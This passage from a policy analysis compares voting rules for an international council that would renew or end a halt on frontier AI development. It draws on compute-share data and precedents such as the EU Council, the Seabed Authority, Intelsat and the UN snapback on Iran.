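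The smaller founders would have some power that does not depend on votes about a halt. The plan places half of the project's data centres outside the United States and gives the leaders of all founding members access to switches that can shut the data centres down. If technically possible, it would also divide the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Four founders could then keep the weights locked after a halt had formally ended. They could also block the release or deployment of a new model indefinitely by withholding their consent.

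### Votes in proportion to computing capacity

A council could also weight votes by each country's share of the world's AI computing capacity, much as the IMF weights them largely by money. None of the three drafts proposes this, but it is a simple way to test the effect of tying votes to power over the technology.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the independent research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The figures come from an October 2026 analysis of customs records.

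With these shares, the United States could stop any renewal, because the rest of the world has only 28 percent. It could also pass alone the first approval and the renewals at 60 and 70 percent. It would need other votes only for the renewal at 80 percent, and China's would be enough. To stop that renewal against American wishes, China would need the support of countries with more than 10 of the remaining 18 points. The other countries could not stop it without China, even if they all voted against it. China could block a renewal alone only if the threshold were above 90 percent.

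China's power to block renewal depends on whether the council weights votes by number of chips or by their performance. According to Epoch AI data reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their performance, because many of its chips are weaker. If each chip counted equally, China could block renewal alone once the threshold rose above 82 percent, instead of the 90 percent needed when votes are weighted by performance.

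| Basis for votes | United States | China | Others | US can renew alone up to | China has a sole veto above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 72% | 90% |
| Performance of large chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | 75% | 85% |
| Projected capacity, 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 69% | 85% |

The second row uses an older Epoch AI dataset. The third uses assumptions from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, with the remainder assigned to the United States. The three rows measure different things, so they do not show a trend. In the 2031 case, Europe has 5 percent and the other countries outside the United States and China have 11. China and Europe together would hold exactly 20 percent, which would be enough to block if the treaty required "more than 80 percent" but not if it required just 80 percent.

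The United States' share of total capacity is still rising. It acquired 78 percent of the new capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If its share of the total reached 80 percent, it could pass all four of Ackerman's votes alone, and no group of other countries could end a halt that it supported.

Compute-weighted votes would also reward a state for buying more of the chips that the halt is meant to control, perhaps between one renewal and the next. A state would have to declare its chips to receive votes for them, which would help inspectors, but one planning a secret project would probably give up the votes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total capacity. If the 10 percent figure included smuggled chips in that proportion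 and China did not declare them, its voting share would fall to about 7 percent.

The council would also need to decide whether a data centre's votes belong to its host country or its owner's country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A country that hosted their data centres would gain votes from them only if votes went to the host.

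### Is a veto the price of joining?

The main argument for giving frontier AI states a veto is that a halt would not last long without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would probably gain only a couple of years unless other countries joined or the two could stop them. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. MacAskill similarly gives the United States a majority because he thinks the likely alternative is American domination without any international project.

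A veto may also prevent a dangerous attempt at enforcement. The MIRI draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. If a council outvoted a nuclear power on an emergency limit and that power violated it, the council might have to choose between ignoring the violation and attacking the power's data centres. A veto keeps the disagreement inside the council, at least at first. It also protects each rival from a halt designed mainly to benefit the other.

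The states with a veto may have the most to gain from ending a halt, yet Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. Under their draft, the council may invite other states to take part in a debate, but only council members vote.

Frontier states need to join, but that also doesn't prove they need a veto over every emergency step. A government might accept a permanent ban only if it could veto amendments, yet still agree to let a majority tighten a limit for a few months. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Executive Council can outvote either of them. This is only modest evidence, because neither country's economy depended on chemical weapons the way their leading companies now depend on AI. But it makes the earlier draft's majority vote more plausible than the switch to consensus might suggest.

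A veto over pause orders is the hardest to defend. These orders respond to evidence about particular training runs, and the host state could cancel one just when the evidence was most alarming. Its objection that rivals might abuse the power to order pauses has some merit, but a short pause would harm it much less than a lasting change to the general limits, which could weaken its position for years. The case for a veto over such changes is therefore stronger.

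If being indispensable earns a state a veto, it is also hard to limit vetoes to two states. MacAskill lists threats other countries could make to gain a share of control, such as refusing to supply the United States with the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced of these machines, and could claim a veto on the same grounds as the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but neither proposal gives it a founding seat, because of its dispute with China.

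## Rules that keep the blocking group from becoming too small

A council can vote repeatedly on an emergency measure without letting the blocking minority shrink to four states or to one. Its treaty could cap the threshold, set a minimum number of blocking states, or count groups of states separately. The treaty could also lower the threshold when a decision takes too long, or keep the measure in force until the council votes to end it.

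Each of these rules changes how many states are needed to end the measure. Some also change how many can keep it in force when a majority wants it to end, so a rule that weakens a few opponents may give a few supporters the same kind of power. The table gives both numbers for a council of 15 with one vote per state. The numbers for the falling threshold apply if the measure stays in force while the council waits.

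| Rule | Fewest states that can end the measure | Fewest that can keep it against a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal at 80 percent | 4 | none can |
| Renewal at two thirds | 6 | none can |
| Renewal at 80 percent, but blocking takes at least six states | 6 | none can |
| Renewal at two thirds, with a veto for a majority in any of three groups of five | 3 | none can |
| Renewal at 80 percent, falling to 60 percent after 60 days | 4 at first, then 7 | 1, but only for the 60 days |
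| Continues unless a simple majority ends it | 8 | none can |
| Continues unless 80 percent vote to end it | 12 | 4 |

### A cap on the rise

With a cap at two thirds, a council of 15 never needs more than ten votes for a renewal, whereas Ackerman's last step requires 12. Blocking a renewal therefore always takes at least six states. Ten steady supporters, who would lose a halt at Ackerman's second renewal, could keep renewing it under the cap. In general, if blocking should always take at least *m* of *n* states, the treaty can require at most *n* − *m* + 1 votes.

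States have often accepted a two-thirds majority for important decisions. Forethought lists the World Health Organization, which uses it for budgets, amendments and suspending members, and the World Trade Organization, which uses it to admit new members but requires three quarters to waive an obligation.

With weighted votes, the cap also has to be low enough that the largest member cannot block renewal alone. In the council of A to E, where A has 30 of 100 votes, a two-thirds cap prevents the sole vetoes that A and B gain at 80 percent. Because the votes come in multiples of five, two thirds means 70 votes in practice, and the smallest blocking groups are the same as at Ackerman's 70 percent step. No cap can prevent a sole veto if one state has half the votes or more, as the United States would in MacAskill's project.

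The drawback is that a coalition large enough to reach the cap never needs more votes for later renewals. In South Africa, a two-thirds cap would have required 267 votes, one more than the African National Congress held after the 1999 election. With one more seat, the party could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own, whereas Ackerman's 70 percent step would still have required it to win votes from other parties.

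A treaty can address this by limiting the measure's total length, as the IMF's emergency clause does. Because the time limit ends the measure, the voting rule only has to ensure that most states still support it. But a fixed limit ends the measure even if the danger continues, which is the fault Ackerman found in the Polish constitution.

Forethought also cites a survey of people who work at international organisations, in which consensus rules were associated with a lower perceived ability to solve problems. This is a reason not to let a threshold rise to unanimity, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 67 and 80 percent.

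### A minimum number of blocking states

The Council of the EU usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so if only three withhold their votes, the proposal passes even if those three contain more than 35 percent of the population.

The four-state minimum dates from the negotiations on a European constitution. *EU Decision-Making After the Treaty Establishing a Constitution for Europe* (Devuyst, 2004) reports that the convention that drafted the text had proposed a simple majority of states with three fifths of the population. Governments raised both figures, which made blocking easier, and added the minimum so that a few large states could not block decisions alone. The constitution never took effect, but the Treaty of Lisbon kept the formula.

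The large states' influence was already in dispute. The Egmont Institute (2013), a Belgian think tank, writes that the convention's formula disproportionately strengthened the large states. Baldwin and Widgrén (2004), in *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty*, pointed out that under the 65 percent rule Germany could have blocked any proposal with any two of the other largest members. With the four-state minimum for blocking, any 24 of 27 states can pass a proposal.

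The four-state minimum still matters after Brexit. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, according to SWP, so without the minimum they could block a proposal with one more state that had about 2 percent. With it, they need two partners. They would still need two if the population threshold rose to 80 percent, even though their combined population would then be enough to block. A minimum group size therefore allows the threshold to keep rising, unlike a cap.

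Some EU votes exclude part of the membership, so a fixed minimum of four states could be too high or too low. For these votes, the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the minimum at one more than the smallest number of participating states that together have more than 35 percent of the participants' population. If two states are enough to pass 35 percent, a blocking group needs at least three.

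When all states have equal votes, a minimum has the same effect as a cap. With weighted votes, it can change the council much more. Suppose the council of A to E keeps its 80 percent threshold but requires at least two states to block. A and B lose their sole vetoes, and any two states can block, because even D and E have 25 votes between them. The weights no longer affect the result, and the council works as if each state had one vote and renewal needed four of five.

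A minimum of three blocking states is too high here, because C, D and E could renew the measure with 45 votes even though A and B, with 55, wanted it to end. To avoid this, the largest states, numbering one fewer than the minimum, must together have less than half of the votes. MacAskill's project fails this test even with a minimum of two, because the United States has 52 percent of the votes and the other members could renew a halt against its wishes with their 48 percent. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

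Large states can also get around a minimum by recruiting small partners. Three large EU states need only one more government, however small, and can offer it something in return. Still, a government that needs partners cannot delay a decision over a private demand as easily as one with a veto. In autumn 2020 Cyprus did not oppose EU sanctions on Belarus but blocked them to get tougher action against Turkey. Under a four-state rule, it would have needed three other governments willing to delay the sanctions over its dispute with Turkey.

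A more serious problem is that outvoted states may not comply. SWP notes that in 2015 the Council outvoted Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on the distribution of refugees. The decision was legally binding, but the EU never fully carried it out. SWP also thinks the United Kingdom's frequent defeats strengthened the campaign to leave the EU. A council that outvoted a frontier AI state on a halt would face the same risk, and it would need that state's cooperation much more.

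Devuyst describes a rule, written for the constitution, that partly protected groups slightly too small to block. A group three quarters the size of a blocking minority could oblige the Council to do all it could to address the group's concerns, within a reasonable time and without missing binding deadlines. A similar rule could suit renewal votes, since it would give a frontier AI state a right to negotiate without letting it stall until the deadline passed.

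### Barring the restricted state from voting

None of this prevents the restricted state from counting toward the blocking minority. A treaty could exclude it from votes on its own case. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on coercive measures such as sanctions.

Compliance with the exclusion has been poor. Security Council Report notes eight cases in which members complied between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Members can also disagree about whether a conflict is a "dispute" and who is a party to it.

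Excluding a restricted state from the renewal vote would matter most if that state could block renewal alone. Where states have equal votes, exclusion may change nothing. In a council of 15 with an 80 percent threshold, a restricted state needs three allies to block renewal. If the council excludes that state and counts only the other 14, renewal still takes 12 votes, so the three allies can block without it.

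### Separate majorities in groups of states

A council can also divide its members into groups and give each group its own say. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, does this in its 36-state council. The 1994 agreement that sets out the rules is available on EUR-Lex.

| States elected as | Seats | How they form chambers |
|---|---|---|
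| Major consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | one chamber |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | one chamber |
| Major exporters of the minerals | 4 | one chamber |
| Developing states with special interests, such as islands | 6 | one chamber with the developing states in the row below |
| Regional representatives | 18 | only the developing states belong to a chamber |

The council first seeks consensus. If that fails, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the members present and voting, and they fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. When all 36 states vote, 13 can block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but three are enough in a chamber of four. Without the chamber rule, three of the 36 could block a decision only if it needed at least 34 votes, or 94 percent.

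The chambers protect the states with the most at stake, but they also create the kind of small veto that a cap or a minimum is meant to prevent. Without the chambers, 24 states could approve a decision that all four of the largest investors opposed. The protection is limited because the three states have to oppose the decision openly rather than abstain.

A treaty can keep the protection and enlarge the blocking group by making the chambers bigger. A majority of a chamber includes at least *m* states only if the chamber has at least 2*m* − 2 members, so a blocking group of four requires chambers of six or more. That would be difficult in a council on AI, where a chamber of frontier AI states might have only two members, the United States and China.

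In a chamber of two states, if a decision needed the support of a majority, either state could block it alone, since a majority of two is two. If a decision failed only when a majority opposed it, both states would have to vote against it to block it.

Another objection is that a simple majority of the council could declare a question procedural and so avoid both the two-thirds rule and the chambers. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto*, a page on a website that collects arguments about the law of the sea, makes this objection but seems to overlook Article 161 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, a question whose category is in doubt needs the higher majority unless the council decides otherwise by that same majority. A treaty with chambers needs a clause like this.

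The United States did not join the Authority, even though the Authority has chambers. Forethought's informal review suggests that the United States stayed out because other states would not accept weighted voting. This is thin evidence about one country's motives, but it suggests that a leading state may want more than a share in a group veto.

Suppose the council of A to E has two chambers, one made up of A and B and the other of C, D and E. Renewal needs 60 percent of the votes and fails if a majority of either chamber opposes it. D and E can then block renewal with only 25 votes. The table compares this rule with the cap and the two minimums.

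| Rule | Smallest blocking groups | Power to act | A's blocking power | E's blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | A, B, CD, CE, DE | 13% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cap at two thirds | AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent, at least two states to block | any two states | 19% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80 percent, at least three states to block | any three states | 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
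| 60 percent with two chambers | AB, AC, AD, BC, CD, CE, DE | 28% | 0.56 | 0.33 |

A prefers the plain 80 percent rule if it wants to be able to end a halt. E does best with a minimum of two, which gives it as much blocking power as A. The states would therefore disagree about which safeguard to adopt, even if they all wanted to abolish sole vetoes.

### A threshold that falls

Intelsat's early rules lowered the threshold for some decisions when members could not agree. The 1964 treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), does not mention the United States in its voting rule. For 14 kinds of important decision, it required the supporters' votes to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. For four of these (the type of satellite system, budget categories, contracts and launches),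 the margin fell to 8.5 if the governing committee had not decided within 60 days.

The United States was the largest member, with 61 of 100 votes. The European members together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. A decision therefore needed 73.5 votes at first and 69.5 after 60 days.

| | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| United States can block alone | yes | yes |
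| All European members together can block | yes | no |
| Fewest members that can block without the United States | 5 | 7 |

The drop removed Europe's veto as a bloc. The United States kept its veto, because the other members had only 39 votes, but under the lower margin it still needed allies with 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States had insisted on including these three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

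Europe could have lost its veto even without the drop, because all the original members' shares shrank in proportion when new countries joined. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could have voted with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to reach the 12.5 margin without European support.

In a renewal vote, a falling threshold would let opponents delay the decision but not stop it for good. If the threshold in the council of A to E started at 80 percent and dropped to 70 after 60 days, A and B could each block renewal alone for the first 60 days, but after that each would need a partner to block it.

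Supporters who already have enough votes for the lower threshold may simply wait. They then have no reason to make concessions, and the higher threshold becomes a formality. Forethought notes that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. This could mean that the 60 days encouraged compromise, or that the Europeans gave in because they knew they would lose later.

The rule also suits Intelsat better than an emergency, because a satellite organisation has to choose a satellite eventually, but a council does not have to renew a halt. If the halt stays in force during the 60-day wait, its supporters get two extra months even if they never had enough votes. If it lapses during the wait, its opponents get what they wanted before the second vote. A shorter wait that ends by the expiry date would avoid both problems, for example with the first vote 30 days before the halt expires and the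 second on its last day.

Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, dropped the falling threshold and capped the American share at 40 percent. Important decisions needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 percent could still have blocked them. The agreement prevented this by also letting a decision pass if all but three governors approved it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States accepted this rule, which was much the same as the EU's four-state minimum and came more than 30 years before it.

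### When the measure continues unless the council ends it

Under a reversed vote, the measure stays in force until the council votes to end it. The formula for the smallest blocking group still applies, but the group now consists of the measure's supporters. If ending a halt takes 12 of 15 votes, four states can keep it going against the wishes of the other 11. In the council of A to E at 80 percent, A or B could keep the halt in force alone, as could any two of C, D and E. These are exactly the groups that could end it under an 80 percent renewal rule.

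The Seabed Authority uses a reversed vote for mining and exploration plans. When its expert commission recommends a plan, the council approves it automatically, normally after 60 days, unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. In a chamber of four, two supporters can block a majority for rejection, so two of the council's 36 states can save a plan that the other 34 oppose.

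The best-known example among states is the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council set it up in July 2015 in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal. The earlier sanctions ended in January 2016, after the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps. If a party to the deal formally complained that Iran was seriously violating it, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Unless that resolution passed, the old sanctions returned.

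Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions. But this vote was on continuing the relief, so a veto by the United States, the United Kingdom or France would bring the sanctions back, even if the other 14 Council members opposed them.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions for six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no veto decided the outcome. The case is therefore an example of how the procedure works, but not of a small group overriding a majority.

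That almost happened in August 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, most of them arguing that it had no right to start the procedure because it was no longer a party. The Council's president took no action, and the other members continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. When one state can force a result, states argue instead over whether it may start the procedure.

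After the 2025 result, the EU restored its own sanctions, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid and declared in October that Resolution 2231 had expired. A reversed vote can keep a restriction legally in force without making the states that oppose it comply. This would be a serious weakness in an AI halt if one of the opposing states hosted large training runs.

The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, uses a reversed vote to start emergency measures. Its members must reduce demand and share oil if the group loses at least 7 percent of its normal supply. The secretariat determines whether this has happened, and the measures then take effect unless the governing board stops them by a special majority. A minority of countries that fear shortages can therefore preserve the sharing requirement even if most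 governments would rather keep their oil.

Such a rule needs a trigger that governments find hard to dispute. Oil supply is fairly easy to measure, but experts disagree about how to measure the danger from an AI system. Even for oil, governments have preferred to decide case by case. The agency never activated the automatic system in its first 50 years, though it released emergency stocks through separate decisions in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022.

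Clear criteria can also make a renewal less dependent on votes. In July 2026 the Seabed Authority's council extended a company's exploration contract after finding that the company had met all the criteria, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Some council members objected because a sister company was trying to mine the same areas outside the Authority's rules. Fixing criteria in advance risks leaving out reasonable objections like this one.

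The most serious danger of a reversed vote is that a restriction stays in force after it has served its purpose because a few states benefit from it. A final expiry date reduces this danger. The power to restore sanctions on Iran was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the nuclear deal was adopted, and the three European governments used it less than two months before that date.

If a simple majority can end a halt, a minority can neither end it nor prolong it against a majority. In a council of 15, any eight states could end it at any time. Abstentions would help the halt's supporters, since a motion to end it with seven votes in favour, two against and six abstentions would fail. But states would also know from the start that the halt had no expiry date, although in Dziuda and Loeper's model this matters less when a simple majority can end it.
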